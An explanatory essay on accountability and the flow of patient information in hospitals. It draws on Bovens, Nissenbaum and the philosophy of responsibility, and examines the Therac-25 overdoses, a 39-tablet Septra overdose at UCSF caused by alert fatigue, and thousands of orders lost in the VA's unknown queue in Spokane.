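# Accountability and the flow of patient information between people and machines in hospitals

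## Accountability and information in hospital care

Many people and, increasingly, machines share the work of hospital care. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technicians divide a patient's care and hand it over at each change of shift. They use an electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient records and lets clinicians place orders, as well as alarms, infusion pumps, laboratory analysers and programs that calculate a patient's risk of an illness. Many of these machines do not use artificial intelligence (AI), but a growing number do. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the United States regulator of medical devices, had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Their review of how American hospitals govern AI lists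 unclear accountability as one of four gaps in the rules.

When care goes wrong, patients, courts and regulators want to know who is accountable. If several people shared the work, establishing this soon involves asking what each of them knew at the time and why the rest of the information had not reached them.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People use the word "accountability" loosely. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, reviewed the literature on AI in health care and found writers using it to mean liability, responsibility, transparency and answerability. Some engineers had tried to measure it as the reliability or replicability of a system.

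Accountability has a narrower sense in the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about the European Union, but the definition also fits hospitals fairly well. The actor may be a surgeon or the whole hospital, and the forum may be a court, an inspectorate, a professional tribunal or a head of department.

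Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think it is enough that the actor reports and the forum debates. Bovens disagrees, because without the possibility of a sanction the actor is only volunteering information. For a related reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A hospital that publishes its infection rates has been open, but no particular body has questioned it about them. By Bovens's standard, a patient who asks what went wrong is a weak forum, because she can do little about a poor answer unless a court or regulator backs her.

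A hospital is also accountable to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court applies the law and a professional tribunal applies the standards of good practice, so the same conduct may satisfy one but not the other.

Moral responsibility differs from accountability. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or credit them for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Writers often conflate responsibility and liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, but one can easily exist without the other. A hospital may owe a patient compensation for a nurse's mistake although its directors did nothing blameworthy. A doctor may have to explain a death to a review committee and satisfy it that nobody was at fault. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022),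 in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that a person may have to give an account because of their rank, or because they are the one able to explain, without having directly caused the harm.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The person must have acted with an adequate degree of freedom and been aware, in some suitable sense, of what they were doing and its possible consequences.

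The entry illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button and so starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch. Most philosophers would reject that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he had not read the conspicuous warning above the button. Such an earlier failure is called a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that what they do next is wrong.

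In a hospital version of John's case, a nurse gives penicillin to an allergic patient. If a colleague had typed the allergy into a field that the nurse's screen did not display, she has the same excuse as John, and attention shifts to whoever designed or configured the screen. If she clicked past a page that listed the allergy, she may be to blame for not knowing about it.

Philosophers disagree about how far back this reasoning should go. Some argue that people are to blame for an act that led to their later ignorance only if they knew it was wrong when they did it. Blame then depends on a still earlier moment of full awareness, and there may not be one, so the argument threatens ordinary judgements of blame in general. Opponents reply that it excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking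 of the allergy at the time. Many philosophers therefore ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen.

The reasonable-foresight standard fits hospitals better, because much of what a clinician "should have known" was somewhere in the record. But it makes blame depend on how the information reached the clinician. Whether a nurse could reasonably have been expected to see a patient's allergy depends on where it appeared on the screen, how many other warnings surrounded it and how much time she had. Information also matters after the event, because a forum cannot question conduct if no log, printout or witness of it remains.

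AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Bagave and colleagues cite C. Ewuoso's argument that clinicians cannot be completely accountable for decisions they make with an opaque system, since they can hardly control such decisions or foresee their consequences. Some philosophers go further and claim that machines that learn leave nobody responsible at all.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published an essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which described four barriers that computers put in the way of accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated the argument for machine learning. The argument starts from the view that a person is to blame for a harm if he or she caused it by acting faultily. Each barrier either makes the cause or the fault harder to see, or allows someone to be to blame without having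 to answer for the harm.

The best-known obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a small part to an outcome, which makes its cause hard to trace. In a software company, for example, no single person makes every decision about a product, and separate groups write its parts. The finished program also depends on other companies' programs and runs on hardware that may fail. The last person to act before the harm is often not the one who made the decision that mattered.

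Calling software errors "bugs" obscures fault, because if everyone accepts that software contains errors, an error seems unavoidable rather than the result of somebody's poor work. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because a statistical system is bound to be wrong some of the time. They imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can attribute any wrong answer to the 6% error rate they announced in advance. If accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug too, even though their own negligence may have caused it.

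People can also make the computer a scapegoat. Once they have found that "the computer did it", they tend to stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies own and sell software under terms of service in which they deny responsibility for what it does.

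Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents at four sites in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. An operator started each treatment, but one programmer had written the software, AECL had used it to replace some of an earlier model's hardware safeguards, and the company's safety analysis had excluded programming errors.

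The earlier model had related software faults, but its hardware interlocks kept them from injuring anyone. Leveson and Turner write that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. That is sound advice for engineers, but it leaves a forum with many candidates to hold accountable. In one of the lawsuits, lawyers tried to depose the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but the parties settled first. The settlement dealt with liability without the programmer ever giving his account.

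Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can address the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, or start with the person at the top and assign blame down the chain of command. It can pick any member to answer for all, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. Medical disciplinary tribunals follow it when they try to establish how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards. It suits an error that one doctor made, but works less well when each person did roughly what the job required and a fact about the patient did not get from one to the next.

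### What a hospital knows about a patient

That situation is common because knowledge in a hospital is spread across people and machines, and nobody has all of it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a United States Navy ship, argued in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that a crew and its instruments work out the ship's position together, through steps that no one member performs alone. This is called distributed cognition, and a hospital works in much the same way. The night nurse knows that the patient looked worse at four in the morning, the pump stores the infusion rate, the EHR contains last week's blood results, and the patient's daughter knows which tablets he really takes.

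*Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) argues that digital systems take over tasks that clinicians used to do explicitly, such as cross-checking information and tracking a patient's identity. Clinicians then come to depend on the software to do these tasks properly. When it fails, they may lack the information or authority to correct the problem, and it may be unclear whose job it was to check. The article presents a theory, drawing on incident reports, of how such failures happen, but does not estimate how often they occur.

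One laboratory test shows how many joints the system has. Suppose a doctor wants to know a patient's potassium level, which can be dangerous if it is too high or too low. In a simplified hospital the information moves like this:

1. The doctor enters an order in the EHR.
2. The EHR passes the order to a nurse, as a task and a printed label.
3. The nurse draws the blood and sends the labelled tube to the laboratory.
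4. The laboratory's analyser measures the sample and passes the reading to the laboratory's own computer system.
5. That system sends the result to the EHR.
6. A doctor, by now perhaps a different one, reads the result there and acts on it.

That makes six transfers. If each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six work is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. About 59 in every 1,000 tests therefore fail somewhere in the chain. The 99% is an assumption, but failures would add up across transfers at any success rate below 100%. The staff at any one transfer see about ten failures in every 1,000 tests, which may seem respectable to them. To get 99% of tests through the whole chain, every transfer would have to work about 99.83% of the time.

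In practice, failures are not fully independent. The total would be only 10 in 1,000 if the same ten tests failed at every step, and 60 if no test failed twice. Failures also cluster across patients. Jabin notes that a mistake in the configuration of a shared system can affect many people before anyone recognises it. A hospital with the same average could therefore go weeks without trouble and then have many failures in one afternoon. People catch some failures. A doctor who expects a result by noon may telephone the laboratory, but she has to remember that she is waiting for it, and the doctor who takes over from her at noon may not know that there was a test.

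### Five ways in which information fails

It helps to distinguish five kinds of failure in the cases that follow: information may be lost, crowded out, distorted, discounted or withheld. These labels are a working classification, not an established one. Leveson and Turner's account of the Therac-25 accidents contains an example of each kind.

The first known overdose took place at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. The machine's printout feature was off, so there was no paper copy of the treatment data.

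Information is crowded out when so much else arrives with it that the recipient doesn't notice it. Therac-25 operators saw malfunction messages constantly, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. Such a failure is awkward for the recipient afterwards, because a log will show that the message appeared.

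Information can be distorted before it reaches the operator. In Hamilton, Ontario, the radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was standard practice, and pressed it four more times as the machine kept stopping. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with a usual single dose of about 200. An operator who believes a false display has a good claim to be excused on grounds of ignorance.

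Information is discounted when the recipient gets it but does not believe it. The patient in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The patient was right and had the best evidence, but for some time her doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the same machine.

Information about an accident may fail to reach a hospital because someone withholds it or because it gets lost. After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four users in the United States and told them to check part of the machine by eye before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. In February 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, suspected an overdose of its own. AECL told the hospital that no other incidents had occurred, although the company had known about Hamilton since the previous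 July. Whoever wrote to Yakima may have concealed this. But FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the news may have got lost inside the company. The staff in Yakima could not tell which had happened.

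## An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco and the problem of too many alerts

The Therac-25 operators got used to malfunction messages because most of them had nothing to do with safety. In July 2013 a doctor and a pharmacist at a children's hospital in San Francisco dismissed two correct warnings for much the same reason, and a 16-year-old boy swallowed about 39 times his usual dose of the antibiotic Septra.

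The hospital belongs to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Most public knowledge of the error comes from Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine there, who put it at the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). He sat in on the hospital's internal review and interviewed everyone involved. No outsider would have had that access, but he was writing about his own colleagues, and they were explaining their actions after they knew the outcome.

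### How one tablet became 39

The patient, whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. According to *The Error*, the chapter that opens the story, he came into hospital on 26 July for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one Septra tablet twice a day.

A double-strength tablet of Septra contains two drugs, 160 mg of trimethoprim and 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole. Alshehri, Alghuraybi and Ayoub (2023) point out in *Evaluation of Weight-Based Co-trimoxazole Dosing in a Saudi Tertiary Hospital* that doctors do not all write the dose in the same way. In the United States, "960 mg" means 960 mg of trimethoprim, which is six double-strength tablets, while in other countries it means the two drugs together, which is one tablet.

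A different ambiguity caused the error at UCSF. Doctors often scale children's doses to body weight, and the order screen accepted a dose in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram. The doctor did not realise that it was on milligrams per kilogram, says Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*. The boy was small for his age, at about 85 pounds according to the chapter *The Patient*. The figures fit together if the doctor typed the amount of trimethoprim in one double-strength tablet:

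- Weight: 85 lb ÷ 2.205 = about 38.6 kg
- Intended dose: 160 mg, or one tablet
- Dose ordered: 160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = about 6,170 mg
- Tablets needed: 6,170 ÷ 160 = about 38½, which Wachter usually rounds to 39

If a doctor orders one tablet's worth of a drug per kilogram, the patient gets one tablet for every kilogram he weighs, whatever the tablet's strength. A 70 kg adult would have got 70 tablets.

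### What each person saw

The doctor was a resident, qualified but still training in her specialty. According to *The Doctor*, she had taken the required ten hours of computer training and had used the same EHR at medical school. When she entered the order, an alert warned of an overdose and she dismissed it. Alerts were a constant nuisance to her, and even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one.

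The order went next to a pharmacist. *The Pharmacist* explains that UCSF did not let any order pass straight from doctor to nurse, and that his job was to approve every medication order for the children's service. He saw an overdose alert too, and dismissed it. In an interview for Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter said the pharmacist shared a room the size of a motor home with three others and was dealing with alerts on many other orders.

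A $7 million robot then picked out the tablets. In earlier years, a technician would have poured them from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

The nurse had been in the job for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), thirty-nine wrapped tablets seemed a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system showed that the dose was 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

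| Step | What was in view | What it seemed safe to assume | What the step tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | The dose and an overdose alert | A pharmacist would review the order | The dose, against a limit |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order and a second overdose alert | The doctor had meant this dose | The dose, against a limit and his own judgement |
| Robot | An approved order | Not applicable | Nothing about the dose |
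| Nurse | 39 tablets | A doctor and a pharmacist had both checked the dose | The dose, against her sense of what was normal |
| Barcode scan | The code on the first tablet | Not applicable | The tablets, against the order |

The two alerts tested the order itself, and they were right. Once the pharmacist had approved the order, though, the machines only helped carry it out accurately. Wachter says the barcode's job at that stage is to "defend the order". It protects a patient from a nurse who picks up the wrong drug or the wrong number of tablets, but if the order is wrong, a correct scan shows only that the nurse is about to give exactly what the mistaken order specifies.

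According to *Warning! Don't Miss Important Computer Alerts* (Grissinger, 2010), pharmacists typically check a medicine by comparing the order, the label and the finished product with one another. They are also supposed to judge whether the medicine is appropriate, but the comparison won't reveal a wrong dose if it appears in all three.

The nurse knew that the order had gone through a doctor and a pharmacist, and she believed that scanning the barcode would show for certain whether it was right. In Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter said that the scan ended her concerns. The chapter *The Nurse* treats this as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Her belief was still reasonable for somebody who did not know how the scanner worked. She thought the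 scan was a third independent confirmation, but it added nothing to the first two.

Wachter may be too confident that a technician with a jar would have caught the error. AHRQ PSNet, a United States government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed four vials, but she collected 32 from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to give them. Handling that many vials herself did not stop her, and the patient died within minutes.

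### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many that did not matter. Wachter reports that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000, or more than 6,000 a day in total. Monitors in the intensive care units produced another 2.5 million alerts a month. When an interviewer asked one nurse how she would know to be scared about a patient, she said silence would worry her.

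Barbara Drew, a nurse-researcher at UCSF, had studied those monitors for decades. According to *The Alerts*, she had seen false alarms set off emergency calls, and patients die after weary nurses silenced the alarms. In 2014 she and her colleagues published a count of one month's alarms in the hospital's adult intensive care units. The primer *Alert Fatigue* summarises it as more than 2 million alerts from 66 beds, or 187 per patient per day. But 2 million alerts over 66 beds and 30 days is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the two figures must count different things. The 187 probably covers only audible alarms, since it equals about one every eight minutes, close to the "six or seven minutes" between audible alerts that Wachter mentions.

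Poor software only partly explains why there are so many false alerts. Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose doctors enter 100,000 medication orders and 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose. The software flags 99% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

- Dangerous orders: 100, of which the software flags 99
- Safe orders: 99,900, of which it flags 4,995
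- Total alerts: 5,094
- Share of alerts that are correct: 99 ÷ 5,094 = about 1.9%

The last figure is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. If one order in ten were dangerous, about 69% of the same software's alerts would be correct. At 1 in 1,000, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, but would also let through all 99 dangerous orders that the software had caught. If the software also caught the one it missed, the share of correct alerts would hardly change. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software would have to flag only about 0.1% of safe orders instead of 5%. The same arithmetic applies to alerts from models that predict illness.

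This is a weaker excuse for the alerts in the Septra case. Few legitimate orders can be for 39 times the usual dose, so a separate warning used only for doses that large would probably have been right most of the time. Wachter compares the order to a road sign with a speed limit of 2,500 miles per hour.

### Overrides and attempts to cut the number of alerts

Clinicians override most alerts, and often they are right to. A conference abstract published by the American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP, 2018) examined warnings that two drugs might interact. Clinicians overrode 15,318 of the 16,011 warnings they saw, or 95.7%. Two reviewers judged 564 of these overrides and found 45.4% appropriate.

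That percentage makes the clinicians look worse than they were, because the reviewers included every override of a top-severity alert but only a sample of the rest. Among the less severe alerts, 68.7% of overrides were appropriate, and weighting the groups by their true size raises the overall figure to about 68%. The top-severity alerts are more worrying. Clinicians overrode 87.3% of them, almost the same rate as for the other alerts, and the reviewers could justify only one of those 193 overrides (0.5%).

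Wachter wants hospitals to review their alerts one by one and remove any that people always dismiss. He thinks an unnecessary alert does harm because it makes people less likely to notice the next one. MedCity News summarises his first rule as using alerts sparingly. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) describes a more formal process in which a committee from several professions assesses each proposed alert and reviews it again at set intervals, starting a month after it is introduced.

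The 2018 figures show a danger in removing alerts because staff usually dismiss them. A hospital that did this would have removed the top-severity warnings too. Someone has to judge whether each alert was right, as the two reviewers did, and that takes far longer than counting dismissals.

Hospitals may also have a reason to keep too many alerts. Hussain (2021), in *Alert fatigue as a consequence of external accountability approaches to patient safety*, connects the problem to the demands that outside bodies make on hospitals. One possible reason is that a manager can show a regulator she did something after an accident by adding an alert, but may have to explain the next accident if she removes one. Doctors and pharmacists then have to click through the extra alerts.

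### How the hospital answered for the error

UCSF held a root cause analysis, a structured review of how an error happened. It found numerous faults in the hospital's systems, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). The hospital fired nobody. At the meeting, Wachter told the hospital's risk manager that he needed to write about the case, and she replied, "Oh my God really?" He had to ask the chief medical officer and then the chief executive, who eventually emailed him, "We have to publish this." The boy and his mother agreed to interviews. So did the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, on condition that he changed their names.

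This was unusually open, and Wachter calls it brave, but it was also voluntary. He doubts that he would have got permission if the boy had died, and he said in HealthExec's *The Digital Doctor puts Healthcare's Digitization on the Page* that an outsider would never have heard about the case. By Bovens's definition, publishing the story was transparency. The staff had explained themselves to a forum, the internal review, but the hospital had chosen what to tell the public and when. After the book came out, Wachter said, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote to ask for more details. The letter disappointed him a little because he wanted the authorities to praise hospitals for such openness. But a forum that only praised disclosure could not find out whether the hospital had fixed the problem.

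What the hospital did about the software is harder to establish. UCSF's own article about the book, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), includes the admission that "we gave a kid 39 antibiotic pills", but does not mention any change to the order screen. Some changes would have to come from Epic, the company that makes the EHR. Wachter worries that a hospital that thinks its error is unique will keep quiet about it, so the vendor may never hear of it. He favours a national centre to collect such reports and pass them on, similar to what AECL's users had needed in 1986.

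### The systems view and its critics

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) gives two explanations of the overdose. It first says that the staff gave the wrong dose because the EHR indicated to everyone that it was right. It later says that the system flagged the dose each time and that a human decided each time to keep it. Both explanations are incomplete, because the software warned two people about the dose and then confirmed it to a third.

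People who work on patient safety have mostly preferred the first kind of explanation. Wachter takes his version from the psychologist James Reason. As the chapter *The System* explains, Reason argued that complex organisations contain "latent errors", unsafe conditions that do no harm until something sets them off. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Firing the nurse would not have closed any of the holes, because her replacement would have had the same scanner and the same busy head nurse.

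Wachter accepts most of this but thinks the field took it too far. He told Lean Blog that the early insistence on systems was partly tactical, because doctors who heard the word "error" thought of malpractice suits and would not have cooperated. Later he visited hospitals where staff cleaned their hands only half as often as they should have. Managers said they were "working on the system", although there were gel dispensers every three feet. He concluded that people were choosing to ignore a reasonable rule and should answer for it.

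His distinction between a slip and a choice does not settle the Septra case. Getting the units wrong was plainly a slip. Dismissing an alert takes a deliberate click, but after thousands of false alerts the click becomes a habit, one the hospital had done a good deal to create. The case against the pharmacist is probably the strongest. It was his job to question the dose, he had a correct warning in front of him, and he could have called the doctor. The rule was firmer in a similar case. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a pharmacist who overrode an alert about a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, without phoning the doctor, as hospital policy required. That pharmacist had broken a rule as well as misjudged a dose, and could be held to account for breaking it.

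The nurse is harder to judge than John, who pressed the treadmill button with no idea that anything was wrong. She suspected a problem and told Wachter afterwards that she "knew it was sort of weird". Asking would have taken her a few minutes, so it seems right to say that she had a duty to ask. How much to blame her is less clear, because she was new and on an unfamiliar floor, did not want to look stupid, and didn't feel that she had permission to stop the process, which the hospital could have given her in advance.

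The resident also could not have switched off the Tylenol alerts. In *From cognitive overload to institutional escalation*, Mikkelsen (2026) calls this kind of situation an "accountability trap", in which doctors answer for what happens to their patients while the institution controls much of what makes their work harder, including staffing and the thresholds at which alerts appear. His model is theoretical and untested, but it describes the resident's position well. It would be fair to ask her why she dismissed one alert, but only the hospital and its software supplier could explain why there were so many.

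Error statistics can understate the role of alerts. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet about a study of roughly 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thinks this figure is probably too low, because when a doctor ignores an alert after 57 others that day, whoever classifies the error may not attribute it to technology. He still believes computers make hospitals safer overall, and says he would not go to one without electronic records and barcodes.

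## Lost medical orders at United States veterans' hospitals

A new record system at a veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, failed to deliver thousands of doctors' orders and did not warn the doctors. In San Francisco, by contrast, a doctor and a pharmacist received correct warnings but dismissed them because they saw so many that did not matter.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals for veterans. In 2018 it set out to replace VistA, its decades-old EHR, with a commercial system from Cerner. The Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane switched first, on 24 October 2020. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, a few weeks before VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's independent watchdog, published its findings on the lost orders.

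### How an order disappeared

VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) traces the losses to a drop-down menu. A doctor who wanted a patient to come back for a follow-up appointment had to choose a clinic from it. Cerner was responsible for linking each type of order to the places that could carry it out, a job known as mapping. But the menu listed every location in the hospital, including those with no link to the order in question. An order went astray like this:

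1. The doctor chose a location that had no link to that type of order.
2. The system accepted the doctor's signature, and the order appeared to have gone through.
3. The software could not match the order to a destination, so it placed the order in a list called the unknown queue.
4. The clinic received nothing, so nobody there scheduled the patient.

The queue was meant to hold undeliverable orders until a person could correct them, but staff in Spokane did not know it existed. One VA official compared the arrangement to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush. Even after the staff found out, they could not list the queue's contents themselves until March 2022, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily report. They then cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

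In VistA, by contrast, a doctor who entered an invalid order saw an alert and could not sign the order. This was probably annoying at times, but the doctor, who knew what the patient needed, found out about the problem while still at the screen.

Patients in Spokane were the first to notice a problem, when they asked why they had no appointments for their scans. A radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner on 28 October, four days after the switch, and Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 the next day. Jabin calls failures like this silent because staff tend to discover them through delayed or unexpected care, and seldom through an alert. A missing appointment is particularly hard to notice because the clinic's calendar looks the same as if the doctor had never ordered one. VA's patient safety staff rated the queue as a major, frequent risk that was very difficult to detect.

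### The count of orders and the harm to patients

VA OIG counted more than 11,000 orders that the system failed to deliver between October 2020 and June 2021. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and 2,512 were for other services such as follow-up appointments, referrals and heart tracings. In June 2021 VA clinicians began to check whether the delays had hurt anyone. They made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, classing 2 as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. VA OIG took these figures from VA and did not independently verify them.

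One of the two patients who suffered major harm was a homeless man in his sixties with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted his antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, he called a crisis line from a park and said he had a razor and planned to kill himself. He let the person on the line send for help, and a local hospital admitted him. Nobody can know whether the follow-up appointment would have prevented the crisis, but it would have given the psychiatrist a chance to recognize the danger beforehand.

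The "minor" label can also mislead. VA uses it when a patient suffered no injury and needed no extra care. It applied the label to a patient with uncontrolled diabetes whose doctor ordered treatment at a pharmacy clinic in March 2021. That order went to the queue too, and the patient got an appointment only after the doctor placed a new order 14 months later. By then another doctor had diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. The delay may not have caused the kidney disease, but the label understates what happened to this patient.

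VA's Deputy Secretary, Donald Remy, disputed the total in his written response. He argued that the radiology orders should not be counted, because most VA hospitals do not let clinicians schedule radiology. He said clinicians had mistakenly created these orders for walk-in patients. He attributed the remaining 2,512 unfilled orders to six weeks in which staff had not managed the queue and Cerner had not reminded them to.

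VA OIG replied that all the radiology orders had gone to the queue and that radiology staff had to deal with each one. Its evidence suggests that each side was partly right. Radiology staff with a particular level of access could find their unprocessed orders in a separate "virtual room", so some of the 8,531 orders were easier to find than the rest. But the 2,000 or so that Cerner found in the first week were orders that staff had copied from VistA for patients who were waiting for scans, so Remy's walk-in explanation does not cover them. A six-week lapse also cannot explain why a diabetic patient waited 14 months.

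The count of harms does not depend on who was right about radiology, since the reviewers reached it by assessing individual cases.

### The contest over blame

VA OIG put much of the blame on the vendor, Cerner. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the unknown queue on a company help forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner manager confirmed that every client had such a queue. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA any usable information about the queue before the switch. A Cerner vice president, whom the company's lawyers had put forward as its expert on the queue, did not know of any such information either.

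Remy gave a different account, writing that the "primary reason an order may go unfulfilled is human error", such as a mistake in data entry. He described the queue as a safeguard that VA and Cerner had developed together, and cited minutes of a January 2020 meeting and a workshop in Kansas City that VA staff attended later that year. He accepted, however, that VA and Cerner had both failed to monitor the queue.

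He was right about human error only in the narrow sense that a doctor had chosen the wrong line in a menu, with no way of telling which lines were wrong. The 1,286 orders in the harm review came from 273 clinicians, and carelessness is a poor explanation for a mistake that so many people made. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021. According to company figures that Remy quoted, the average number of orders in Spokane's queue fell from 1,221 in December 2020 to 28 in May 2022. Daily checks by staff must account for some of that fall, but the better menu presumably helped.

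The claim of joint development is harder to judge. Cerner asserted in a document that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, and cited an email as a record of the approval. VA could not find the email when VA OIG asked for it. The leader and the leader's supervisor both denied knowing about the queue before the switch. VA OIG rejected the claim but changed its own wording. Its draft had stated that Cerner "did not warn VA", while its published report stated that Cerner did not inform VA "end-users", meaning the staff who worked with the system.

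Both statements could be compatible with an approval in January 2020. Somebody at a meeting may have agreed to the unknown queue, as one of many settings, without understanding what it would do to a psychiatrist's order. VA would then have been formally told, but none of the people who needed to know would have heard of it. Auditors have since treated the language of these meetings as a problem. By August 2026, VA had yet to carry out a recommendation to clarify the terms used in workshops so that everyone concerned can take part in decisions about the system's configuration (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

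Remy also made the fair point that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest firmly opposed abolishing the queue when VA asked them about it. Now that they knew how to use it, they thought it made patients safer. VA OIG called this a false choice, since VA could keep the queue and still reduce the number of orders that ended up there.

Jabin argues that blaming individuals for failures of this kind is misleading, because the failures arise from how software, settings and working habits interact. This is a good defence of the doctors, but a weaker one of whoever put unmatched locations in the menu, or of a company that knew from its customers what could happen. The problem of many hands makes these people harder to identify, but it doesn't mean that they had no choice.

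### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in roughly the position of Spokane's doctors. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a system they only partly control fails, which protects the reputations of the system and its makers.

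Remy's remark about human error fits this description. The doctor was the last person to handle the order, and the record contained his or her signature and choice of location. The doctor controlled that choice, but not the contents of the menu, the mapping or the route the order took afterwards. The doctor's lack of knowledge was an even bigger problem than the lack of control because, like John, who mistook the treadmill button for a light switch, the doctor had every reason to think the action was harmless.

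But VA OIG, which had the authority to question both VA and Cerner, publicly rejected this account of who was to blame. Its report mentions no doctor who was disciplined over a lost order. The main effect on staff was extra work. Clinicians spent more than 450 hours reviewing the 1,286 orders, and one manager estimated that completing the work at the hospital took another 597 hours. Another manager described staff as burnt out from "a constant state of hypervigilance". A senior leader in Spokane thought that Cerner should watch the queue itself because the order design was "a set up for clinician failure".

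Elish's concept may fit the remedy better than the original failure. Remy reported that hospitals adopting the system would each name one person to check the queue every day and two as backups. These employees would have the knowledge the doctors lacked, so it would be fair to ask one of them why an order had sat on the list for a month. But they would not control how many orders arrived. If a mapping mistake sent 500 orders to the queue one morning and the person on duty overlooked one, the record would show a lapse by a named employee, and the mapping mistake might get less attention.

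### What officials knew and what Congress heard

VA's safety staff knew by the autumn of 2021 that the new system had harmed patients, and they told their superiors. They prepared a reference document for Remy for a House subcommittee hearing on 2 November. It listed 2 major, 21 moderate and 185 mild harms from the system as a whole, with more than 2,000 safety reports still to review. According to VA OIG, Remy's testimony did not mention patient harm. Later that month he made a virtual visit to Spokane, where staff presented the case of the suicidal veteran.

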